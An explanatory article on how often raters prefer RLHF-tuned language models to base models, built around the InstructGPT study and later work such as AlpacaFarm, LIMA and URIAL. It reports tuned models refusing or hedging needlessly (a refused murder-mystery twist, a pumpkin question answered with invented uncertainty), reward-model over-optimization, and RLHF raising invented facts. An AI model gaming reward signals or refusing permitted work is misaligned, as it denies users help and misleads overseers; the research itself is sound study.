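# How Often People Prefer RLHF-Tuned Language Models to Base Models, and What Those Preferences Show About Quality

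## Base models, tuned models and preference rates

A language model is a program trained to produce text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies rarely release the model produced by this first training, called a base model, to the public without training it further. The best-known method of further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training steers the model towards the kind they chose. To test the tuned model, researchers show people one of its answers and one from the base model and ask which is better. People usually pick the tuned model's answer, and in the best-known result they did so in 85% of comparisons.

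That figure comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper in which OpenAI presented its InstructGPT models. The paper is normally cited by the surname of its first author, Long Ouyang, but "Long et al." refers to the same paper.

### What a base model does with a request

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, mostly in text from the internet. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) identifies this training as part of the problem with GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, because predicting the next word is a different task from doing what the user wants.

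A base model treats a request as the opening of a document and produces a likely continuation, which is sometimes an answer but often something else. Ouyang and colleagues print a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), responded with three more writing assignments in French instead of a story. They asked for stories about a child curious about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a child whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. This is a reasonable continuation, since a web page that opens with one writing assignment may well list others. InstructGPT, at the same size, began a story about a lost and exhausted frog whose only goal was to reach ancient Greece.

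GPT-3 can also continue a question instead of answering it. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote a second question, about what socks can teach us, and answered that one, then wrote and answered another like it. The researchers chose these prompts to bring out the contrast, but they did not hand-pick the outputs. They add that GPT-3 can manage many such tasks if the user words the prompt more carefully, so the examples show what a base model does by default.

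Larger and later base models behave in much the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta. The continuation starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a list of dated events, a stray search term and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, produces two sentences saying that Bush was president and when his two terms began and ended. Both outputs contain the right name, and the tuning here mostly changed where the answer stops and what surrounds it.

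### The three steps of RLHF

The InstructGPT recipe has three steps, and most later descriptions of RLHF follow it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good answers to a set of requests, and the developers train the model further on those examples. The task is still to predict the next piece of text, but the text now consists of requests followed by suitable answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already answers questions instead of adding to them.

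Next the developers train a reward model to predict which answer a rater would choose. (A rater is a person who compares or scores answers; many papers write "labeler" or "annotator".) For each of about 33,000 prompts, the InstructGPT team had a rater rank between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so each ranking provides many comparisons. The reward model learns from these comparisons to give any answer a single number, the reward, which is higher for answers that raters would tend to choose.

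The last step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The SFT model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person reads these answers. The reward model stands in for the raters, imperfectly, and a model that chases its scores too hard can end up with answers that score well and that people would dislike. To limit this, the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. Leaving out a further term, which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, the quantity to maximize is

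reward(x, y) − β · log( P_tuned(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and each P is the probability that a model gives to that answer. The team set β, the strength of the penalty, to 0.02. Take an answer of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), each of them 20% more likely under the tuned model than under the SFT model. The penalty is then 0.02 × 200 × log(1.2), or about 0.73. The answer has to earn at least that much extra reward to be worth the drift.

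Tuning took little computing power compared with the original training. Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days for training the largest GPT-3, 4.9 for its supervised fine-tuning and 60 for the reinforcement learning. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second. OpenAI concluded that tuning mainly "unlocks" abilities the base model already had but users found hard to reach by prompting.

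### What tuning covers in 2026

That conclusion fits the models of 2022 better than those of today. RLHF is now, in Lambert's words, "just one piece of post-training", which covers everything developers do to a model after the base stage. One prominent addition, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this check as matching the answer in mathematics and running the program for code. Some developers also train on preferences without a separate reward model. The models in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), for instance, were trained with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. This stage came after supervised fine-tuning and before training with verifiable rewards.

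Commercial developers describe similar mixtures. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on human and synthetic reward signals. Microsoft AI (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach its MAI-Thinking-1 model to reason step by step, use external tools, and follow human preferences and safety signals. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach the models described in *GPT-5.4 Thinking* to reason, and they can produce a long chain of thought before they respond.

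A test of InstructGPT against GPT-3 measured the joint effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. A test of a 2026 model against its own base measures the joint effect of more changes, and some of the advantage may come from better mathematics or a working search tool, which depend little on human preferences. To isolate the effect of RLHF, a tester needs the version of the model from just before that step. Lambert thinks the "unlocking" view will eventually hold only for light tuning, because developers now spend so much more computing power on tuning.

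### From prompt to vote

A pairwise preference test compares two answers to the same prompt, such as the request for the frog story. One answer comes from the tuned model, and the other comes from a base model, an SFT model, a rival product, or sometimes a human writer. A rater sees the prompt and both answers, ideally in shuffled order and without knowing the source of either. The rater then picks one or, if the test allows it, declares a tie. The tester repeats this over many prompts, usually with several raters, and counts the choices.

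A model's preference rate is the share of comparisons in which raters choose its answer over the other model's. If raters choose the tuned model's answer in 170 of 200 comparisons, with no ties, its preference rate is 85%.

Preferences between two answers are sometimes taken from a ranking instead of a direct vote. The InstructGPT raters first scored every answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for specific faults, such as failing to follow the instruction. They then ranked all the answers to a prompt. Each pair of answers in the ranking counts as a comparison, and the higher-ranked answer wins.

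A preference rate counts comparisons rather than people, so a few dozen raters may have supplied all the judgments behind a rate of 85%. The rate doesn't measure how much better the tuned model is, since a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. It also depends on which model the tuned model is compared with. A rater who sees two bad answers must still pick one or call it a tie, and the answer picked counts as a full win.

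### Log-odds and the Bradley–Terry formula

Differences between percentages are also hard to compare, because a 10-point gain removes a fifth of the losses when it starts from 50% but two thirds when it starts from 85%. Statisticians therefore often convert a rate p into its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p/(1 − p) is the number of wins per loss. The conversions below include the 85% rate and InstructGPT's 71% rate against GPT-3 with a better prompt.

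| Preference rate | Wins per loss | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 71% | 2.45 | 0.90 |
| 85% | 5.67 | 1.73 |
| 95% | 19.00 | 2.94 |

On the log-odds scale, zero means an even split, and 85% is almost twice as far from zero as 71% is. Rates below 50% are negative, so 15% becomes −1.73.

Log-odds go together with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that now underlies many rankings of language models. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor one score. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

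P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The gap between the scores, a − b, equals the log-odds of the preference rate. Equal scores give a rate of 50%, and a gap of 1.73 gives 85%. The rate depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has run. If raters prefer A to B in 71% of cases and B to C in 71% of cases, the two gaps of 0.90 add up to about 1.79, so A should beat C in about 86% of cases. This prediction assumes that one number per model is enough to describe raters' preferences. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can happen when each pair differs in a different respect, no set of scores will reproduce the votes.

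Reward models use the same formula but score single answers instead of whole models. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs so that the difference between two rewards represents the log-odds that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. To offset the drift penalty of 0.73 in the earlier example, the new answer must be good enough that, by the reward model's estimate, raters would choose it over the answer it replaces about 67% of the time.

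RLHF trains a model to give responses that raters prefer, and a preference test then measures how often raters prefer them. When similar raters with similar instructions supply both the training comparisons and the test votes, a high preference rate is primarily evidence that the training met its goal, which is a separate question from whether the goal was a good one.

### Four meanings of quality

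A preference rate directly measures only how often raters choose a model's answers. Calling the preferred tuned model "better" can also imply that its answers are more often correct, serve the asker's purpose better, or do people more good over time. These claims are inferences from the votes. They may be sound, but they need evidence of their own.

In another example from Ouyang and colleagues, the prompt is a short program and a question about the purpose of one list in it. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and no answer, though it does answer this question about half the time. InstructGPT wrote a fluent explanation that, the researchers note, is not quite correct. A rater could reasonably prefer that explanation, but the preference would not show that it is correct. In the example about eating socks, InstructGPT wrote a long paragraph on what "some experts" believe about the benefits.

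The user's purpose is harder to judge, because the raters in most tests did not write the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who has only the prompt may misjudge what the user intended, and their raters could not see where the text would be used. For example, someone who asks for a French story about a frog may need it for a class of eight-year-olds, but a rater who sees only the request cannot know that the vocabulary is too hard.

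Preference votes measure long-term benefit even less directly. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a business customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want. Even users who vote on answers to their own questions do so within minutes of reading them. A student may choose a finished essay over a page of hints and be glad of it that evening, but learn less by the end of term.

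## What the InstructGPT study did and found

Ouyang and colleagues wanted to know whether people would prefer InstructGPT's answers in actual use, so they hired contractors to compare answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers. They also measured the same models in other ways, and some of those results conflict with the contractors' preferences.

### Models, prompts and raters

The team trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and tested each alongside the GPT-3 model it came from. They also tested GPT-3 as a prompted base model, which receives an instruction or worked examples before the user's request. To find the best prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and proposed two candidates. The team chose the candidate whose answers received the highest scores from the reward model.

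The study also included SFT models and two RLHF versions. One RLHF version, called InstructGPT, continued training on ordinary text during the reinforcement learning so that it would not lose older skills.

The prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. Customers had written them for an earlier InstructGPT model trained with SFT but not RLHF. The researchers removed near-duplicates, limited each customer to 200 prompts and split the data by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training and test data. The test set held 3,196 prompts from roughly 1,770 customers. Their median length was 49 tokens, and almost all were in English.

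Contractors sorted the customer prompts in the reward model's dataset by type. Customers most often asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement (46% of prompts). They asked a general question in 12% of prompts, for ideas in 11%, and for a summary in 4%.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The same team wrote the example answers for SFT, ranked answers for the reward model and judged answers in the final test. The researchers checked how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how to rank a set of answers, and how well candidates replied to delicate requests. Candidates also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the replies, but made the final selection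 by judgment.

This screening favours people who share the researchers' idea of a good answer. Even so, two raters judging the same pair of answers made the same choice only 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, close to the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier study of summaries. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

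In the final test, raters were instructed to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. The exception was an answer that was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

During training the order had been the reverse, with helpfulness first. Because the votes used to train InstructGPT followed different priorities from those used to test it, the test is a little less circular.

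To put all the models on one scale, the researchers measured how often raters preferred each one to the same comparison model, the 175B SFT model. They chose it because its performance was near the middle of the group. Raters also compared some of the models directly with each other, and the 85% figure comes from one of these comparisons.

### The preference rates

The table gives the rates that Ouyang and colleagues report numerically, with 95% margins of error. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. The team tuned a 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection.

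| Model | Comparison model | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with the contest prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | SFT model | 29.8 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | SFT model | 26.8 ± 2% |

In comparisons with the SFT model, plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with a good prompt did considerably better, supervised fine-tuning did better still, and the RLHF models did best. Average ratings on a 1-to-7 scale put the models in much the same order. The ±3-point margin on the 85% figure suggests that it came from only about 500 comparisons.

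The 85% rate reflects both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the 73.4% rate is the study's closest measure of the effect of reinforcement learning alone. The paper's introduction reports the 73.4% as a rate against "our baseline", which the methods section identifies as the 175B SFT model. The later conference version by Ouyang and colleagues omits that sentence but keeps the chart of rates against the SFT model.

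The reinforcement learning also started from a slightly different SFT model than the one in the test. The starting model had gone through the example answers twice, with some ordinary text mixed in. The test model had gone through them 16 times, and the researchers had picked it for its high reward-model score. The 73.4% is therefore only a rough before-and-after measurement of the reinforcement learning.

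Raters preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters, even when GPT-3 was given the contest prompt. The researchers concluded that RLHF had improved helpfulness on their customers' requests more than a hundredfold increase in size had.

Raters preferred the small InstructGPT, which did what the prompt asked, even though the large GPT-3 was more capable. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, the small InstructGPT scored 55% and the large GPT-3 scored 78%. On translation from French, they scored 25.8 and 38.9 respectively, on a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation.

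The FLAN and T0 models scored about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt and worse than the SFT model, so tuning on just any set of instructions was not enough. The researchers offer two explanations. Public datasets favour tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public datasets may also lack the variety of real requests. InstructGPT also had the advantage of training on prompts from the same source as the test.

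The rates in the table don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula very well. InstructGPT's rate against the SFT model corresponds to a log-odds gap of 1.015, and the SFT model's rate against the FLAN model corresponds to a gap of 0.857. Adding the two gives 1.87, so under the formula InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it did so only 78% of the time in the direct comparison. For T0, the formula gives 88% and the result was 79%. InstructGPT also did slightly worse against prompted GPT-3 than against the SFT model, although the SFT model was stronger on the common scale.

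The direct comparisons may have used different prompts, or raters may have objected to different faults depending on which models they were comparing. Either way, a preference rate calculated through an intermediate model can be wrong by about nine points, even within one study.

### Checks on the result

To test whether InstructGPT had simply learned the quirks of the people who trained it, the team hired more raters from the same two companies who had neither contributed to the training data nor taken the screening test. These new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. They also agreed with one another slightly more often than the original raters did, in 77.3 ± 1.3% of cases.

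This makes it unlikely that the result depends on the particular 40 people or on how OpenAI selected them. It doesn't show whether people outside this kind of paid work would have the same preferences. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users need to be studied.

A related experiment looked at the reward model. The researchers divided the raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the votes of four groups, and tested how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of the left-out raters 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for raters whose votes had been part of the training. (An appendix attaches the two figures to the wrong conditions, but the main text is clear.)

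The three-point loss in accuracy is small, given that guessing would score 50% and two raters agree only about 73% of the time. The raters shared most of the preferences the reward model learned. However, they had all worked under the same researchers, so some of those shared preferences may have come from the instructions.

The prompts may also have biased the comparison. Customers had written them for a model that follows instructions, and the researchers recognized that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these were the beginning of a text for the model to continue, which a base model should be good at. One example was a numbered list of baby names that started with Alfred and Theo and left number three blank.

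The results did not change significantly on prompts that customers had worded to suit GPT-3, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. InstructGPT's lead therefore did not come only from instruction-style prompts. The team left prompted GPT-3 out of this comparison because the prompts were already suited to GPT-3.

### Following instructions and inventing facts

The yes/no labels help explain what the raters liked. InstructGPT more often attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. Raters also judged its language more suitable for a customer assistant. Most labels for harmful content showed no clear difference between the models. According to OpenAI's announcement, sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups and encouragement of abuse were equally rare in both models' answers.

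The raters checked for invented facts on closed-domain tasks, such as summaries, in which the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of these answers and GPT-3 in 41%. Of these two models, then, the one that raters preferred also invented facts less often. But such tasks were only about 12% of the test prompts, and these rates don't measure errors in answers to general questions.

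The SFT model invented facts even less often than InstructGPT. A chart in OpenAI's announcement, which pools the three model sizes, gives rates of 41% for GPT-3, 17% for InstructGPT and 8% for the SFT model. (The paper reports 21% for InstructGPT.) So RLHF roughly doubled the SFT model's rate of invented facts on these tasks, while raters chose the RLHF model in almost three quarters of comparisons. The two results cover different sets of prompts, and raters may have had good reasons to prefer InstructGPT elsewhere. But a tester who had only the votes would have concluded that RLHF improved on SFT, and would have missed that it made invented facts more common.

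The team also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. Human grading showed small but significant gains for the RLHF models, except the 1.3B InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Raters preferred this same 1.3B model to the 175B GPT-3 on customer prompts.

Automatic grading showed much better results than human grading. The share of answers graded both true and informative rose from 25% to 69% for the largest model and from 19% to 29% for the smallest, for which the human graders had found a slight decline. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that the automatic grades exaggerated the gains.

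In the introduction to the longer version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers about twice as often. In the conference version, they write only "more often".

TruthfulQA includes some questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which could have biased the comparison against GPT-3. Without those questions, InstructGPT still scored higher, by a margin only a couple of points smaller.

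### Toxicity and bias

The researchers measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, many of them offensive, for the model to continue. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic texts than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was more toxic, with an average automatic toxicity score of 0.40, against 0.29 for GPT-3. Tuning had made the model more obedient, which reduced toxicity only when the prompt asked for polite and respectful text.

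Human raters scored the three 175B models' continuations of 1,729 of these prompts. They rated how toxic each continuation was and how plausibly it followed from the prompt, then ranked the continuations. Their instructions were to rank the texts by how well each continued the sentence in a respectful, plausible and non-toxic way, and to treat toxicity as the most important criterion whenever all the texts were plausible.

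The SFT model was the least toxic of the three, but it also wrote the least plausible continuations, and raters liked it least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often produced very short or broken text. That would fit its training, since its example answers averaged only 38 tokens on contractor-written prompts and 88 on customer prompts. Very short text rarely contains offensive language or invented facts, but that doesn't make it a good answer, so the raters were right to take plausibility into account.

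RLHF did not reduce bias. The team used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two. They reported this as entropy in bits, where 1 means an even split and 0 means all the probability goes to one sentence. On the Winogender benchmark, which uses pairs like the mechanic example, GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, which covers a wider range of stereotypes, they scored 0.410 and 0.413.

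When the prompt called for respectful language, InstructGPT scored 0.243 on CrowS-Pairs and GPT-3 scored 0.362, where lower scores mean more certainty. This measure treats greater certainty as more bias, which is crude because it penalizes any confident choice, including one that goes against the stereotype.

### Losses on public benchmarks

Tuning also made the model worse at some standard tasks, which the researchers call an "alignment tax". Their main remedy was to mix training on ordinary text into the tuning. The scores below are for 175B models that were given no worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP are reading tests, scored by how closely the words in the answer match those expected.

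| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF without ordinary text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The practice on ordinary text recovered much of the loss on SQuADv2 and in translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It did little for DROP, which requires some reasoning or arithmetic about a passage. Strengthening the drift penalty was not a substitute, since even 100 times the usual penalty did not fully restore the scores in tests on the 1.3B model.

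Some of the remaining loss seems to come from the form of InstructGPT's answers more than from a weaker ability to find them. With a few worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within two points of it on DROP, but still trailed it by about three points in translation.

Adding training on ordinary text did not change raters' votes much, although it raised scores by ten points in translation and sixteen on SQuADv2. The customer prompts were almost all in English, and few involved finding facts in a passage, so raters had little chance to see that the model had become worse at these tasks. A preference rate can stay level while the model gets much worse at something the test prompts rarely require.

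### Hedging

The researchers noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. For example, they asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and they think the pumpkin would very likely explode. InstructGPT wrote that nobody could predict the result accurately, listed factors such as the ball's weight and the pumpkin's material, and mentioned only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated.

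Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions were partly responsible for InstructGPT's hedging. They had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Raters may then have favoured hedged answers in general, and InstructGPT would have learned that preference through the reward model. This is a guess, since the team did not test it by training a second model under different instructions. It is plausible because a rater can see at a glance that an answer is cautious but may need time to work out whether the caution is justified.

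GPT-3 answered the same question by saying that the pumpkin is a strong magnet and pulls the cannonball in. A rater comparing the two answers would sensibly choose InstructGPT's hedged one, and that choice would count as a full win for InstructGPT even though the researchers list the answer among its mistakes.

The InstructGPT paper gives a different explanation for the answer about eating socks, in which the model went along with a false premise. Few training prompts contained false premises, so the model had little opportunity to learn to reject them. The instructions for raters in the final test did cover false premises. For a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail, they required the answer to correct the premise rather than just call the matter unclear.

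### Limits that the researchers state

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge limits on whose preferences they measured. They kept the team of raters small so that they could work with it closely, and it does not represent everyone who uses or is affected by such models. The researchers' own preferences also influenced the ratings, since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. The customers were not a representative group either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list, and the first names on that list came from its own employees.

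Perhaps the greatest limitation of the InstructGPT models, according to the paper, is that they usually do what the user asks, even when the result could cause harm. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT suggested choosing a quiet corner and switching bar codes. GPT-3 gave a useless but harmless response to the same prompt, listing other questions such as how to get away with murder.

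Outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly. In the checklist attached to the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues state that they did not release the code and data needed to reproduce the main results, and that they published only excerpts from the rater instructions because the full text was very long. The models that customers could use also differed slightly from those in the paper. OpenAI trained them on the same human feedback but with a somewhat different method.

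To save money, the researchers had only one rater judge most comparisons. With a single vote per pair, nobody can tell whether almost all raters would have preferred the same answer or whether they would have split evenly. The researchers add that where people disagree, training a model on the average preference may be the wrong goal. If a text mainly affects a minority group, for instance, they suggest giving more weight to raters from that group.

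The raters were also not the customers who had written the prompts. They could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. They marked the intent as unclear in about 8% of the test prompts, a figure that excludes any prompts they misunderstood without noticing.

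## Choosing what to compare against, and on which prompts

Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 had a good prompt, which was some text added before the user's request. So changing the comparison model's prompt can change a preference rate by 14 points, even when the model under test stays the same. The choice of requests and the settings for generating answers can also change the rate.

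### A raw base model

A comparison with a raw base model measures the effect of everything the developers did after the base stage, and also whether the base model produced an answer at all. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes four ways base models respond: they repeat the question, make up further questions, add background, or answer in a way people dislike. In the first three cases the rater has no real answer to judge, and the tuned model wins almost by default.

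Lin and colleagues also measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, a tuned model from Meta, answer 1,000 requests, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token of the answers, given the same preceding text. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were largest near the start of an answer and in words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", while most of the factual words matched.

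This suggests that much of the gap between the two models lies in the form of the answer. But the measure favors the base model, because at every step it was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun and that it might never have started on its own. A small share of the tokens can also matter a great deal, since a single "cannot" turns help into a refusal.

### A base model with a prompt

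Worked examples in front of the request give a base model a pattern of questions and answers to continue. This removes part of the format gap, and the two InstructGPT rates allow a rough estimate of how much. In log-odds, 85% is 1.735 and 71% is 0.895, so the prompt closed

1.735 − 0.895 = 0.84

of the original 1.735, or about 48%. If GPT-3 with the prompt stands 0.84 above GPT-3 without it, the Bradley–Terry formula also predicts how often raters would choose the prompted version in a direct comparison:

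1/(1 + exp(−0.84)) ≈ 70%

Both results assume that one score per model accounts for all the votes, and that the two rates come from similar requests and raters. These assumptions are doubtful, since similar predictions for the FLAN and T0 models missed by about nine points. Even if they hold, the margins of error on the two rates mean that the share could be from about 35% to 62%, and the predicted rate from 63% to 76%.

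The split also depends on the prompt, and a better prompt than the contest prompt might have closed more of the gap. Lin and colleagues carefully designed a prompt called URIAL, which is about 1,000 tokens long. It contains general rules for a helpful, honest assistant, followed by three requests with answers. The answers open with a greeting, and two of them list numbered points and end by offering more help.

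GPT-4 then graded the answers from 1 to 5. For helpfulness, Llama-2-7b scored 3.05 with a bare question-and-answer template, 3.32 with ordinary worked examples and 4.22 with URIAL. Meta's RLHF-tuned version scored 4.10. How well a base model compares therefore depends heavily on its prompt, and a published preference rate against one is hard to interpret without seeing that prompt.

On 100 randomly chosen requests, human raters also preferred Llama-2-70b with URIAL to its RLHF-tuned version in 16.5% of cases, preferred the tuned version in 8.4%, and judged the two equal in the other 75.1%. They preferred the Mistral-7b base model with URIAL to a version tuned with SFT alone in 20.0% of cases, and preferred the tuned version in 8.9%.

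By these figures, tuning brought no advantage, though the tuned Llama may have been handicapped too. When asked for a good twist in a murder mystery, it refused and suggested a scavenger hunt instead. Lin and colleagues had given the tuned models the system prompts that their developers recommend, and they acknowledge that such prompts can make a model prioritize safety.

Among newer models, prompted base models do worse than tuned ones. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on a wider range of base models, including GPT-4's base model. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4, rather than people, grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

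| Model | Base with URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | Base with URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted base models did worst on the follow-up question, probably in part because the URIAL prompt contains only single-turn examples. When Zhao and colleagues added three two-turn examples, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still about a point below the tuned version's 7.73.

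They also tested which parts of the examples help a base model. Without any examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first turn. The full URIAL examples raised this to 6.99, and the three answers without their questions raised it to 6.94. Answers paired with the wrong questions lowered it to 5.04. The examples seem to help mainly by giving the model a form to copy, provided they don't also teach it to answer a question other than the one asked.

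### An SFT model

Comparing the final model with its own SFT model isolates reinforcement learning, which InstructGPT's 73.4% does only roughly.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this test on a small model. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on 10,000 example answers. They then trained the result with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, using a reward model trained on human votes. Crowd workers compared each model's answers to 805 requests with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

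| LLaMA 7B | Preference rate against Davinci003 | Log-odds | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 6.5% | −2.67 | |
| After SFT | 44.3% | −0.23 | 2.44 |
| After reinforcement learning | 55.1% | 0.20 | 0.43 |

SFT produced about 85% of the total gain in log-odds. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would prefer the final model to the SFT model about 61% of the time, well below InstructGPT's 73.4%. By the same calculation, reinforcement learning produced about 59% of InstructGPT's gain over raw GPT-3, compared with 15% here. The studies used different base models, example answers and raters, so neither split is a general rule. SFT's share also depends on how badly the raw model fails, because SFT is the step that first gets it to answer.

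Some of the benefit did not need reinforcement learning. Dubois and colleagues also had the SFT model write 1,024 answers to each request and kept the one the reward model scored highest. These answers had a 50.7% win rate against Davinci003, a log-odds gain roughly 60% as large as the one from reinforcement learning.

Davinci003 was about as strong as the tuned models, so using it as a common opponent made the differences between them easier to see. Against raw LLaMA, the formula predicts win rates of 92% for the SFT model and 95% for the final model. The gap between the two would have shrunk from eleven points to three, which a small test could easily have missed.

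Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, examined the value of reinforcement learning by leaving it out. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. On 300 prompts, crowd workers judged its answers equal to or better than Davinci003's in 65% of cases, Bard's in 58% and GPT-4's in 43%.

The researchers concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in the base stage, and that tuning mainly teaches it which format to use. The result shows how much a small amount of good SFT can achieve. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because LIMA and Davinci003 were built on different base models, and a better base could make up for skipping that step. The 65% includes ties, so it can't be compared with InstructGPT's 73.4%.

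### Human writers

Human writing provides a standard that doesn't come from another model. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic hired freelance writers with good records to write near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. They removed the assistant's last reply, had two RLHF-tuned models write their own, and asked crowd workers to rank the replies. The crowd workers preferred the model trained to be both helpful and harmless to the human writers 56% of the time, and the model trained only to be helpful 51% of the time.

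How impressive these rates are depends on how good the writers' answers were. One writer, asked to explain fracking, began by admitting they didn't know exactly how it works, then gave a statistic that the researchers call arguably misleading, while the model described the process. Bai and colleagues thought many of the prompts were "softball questions", and they expected their models to fall well short of a skilled human assistant in practice.

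For each prompt, the researchers sampled 17 replies from a model and showed raters the one their reward model ranked as the median. This is a sensible way to avoid picking only the best samples, but it also leaves out the worst ones, which an ordinary user would sometimes get.

### When "base model" means a tuned model

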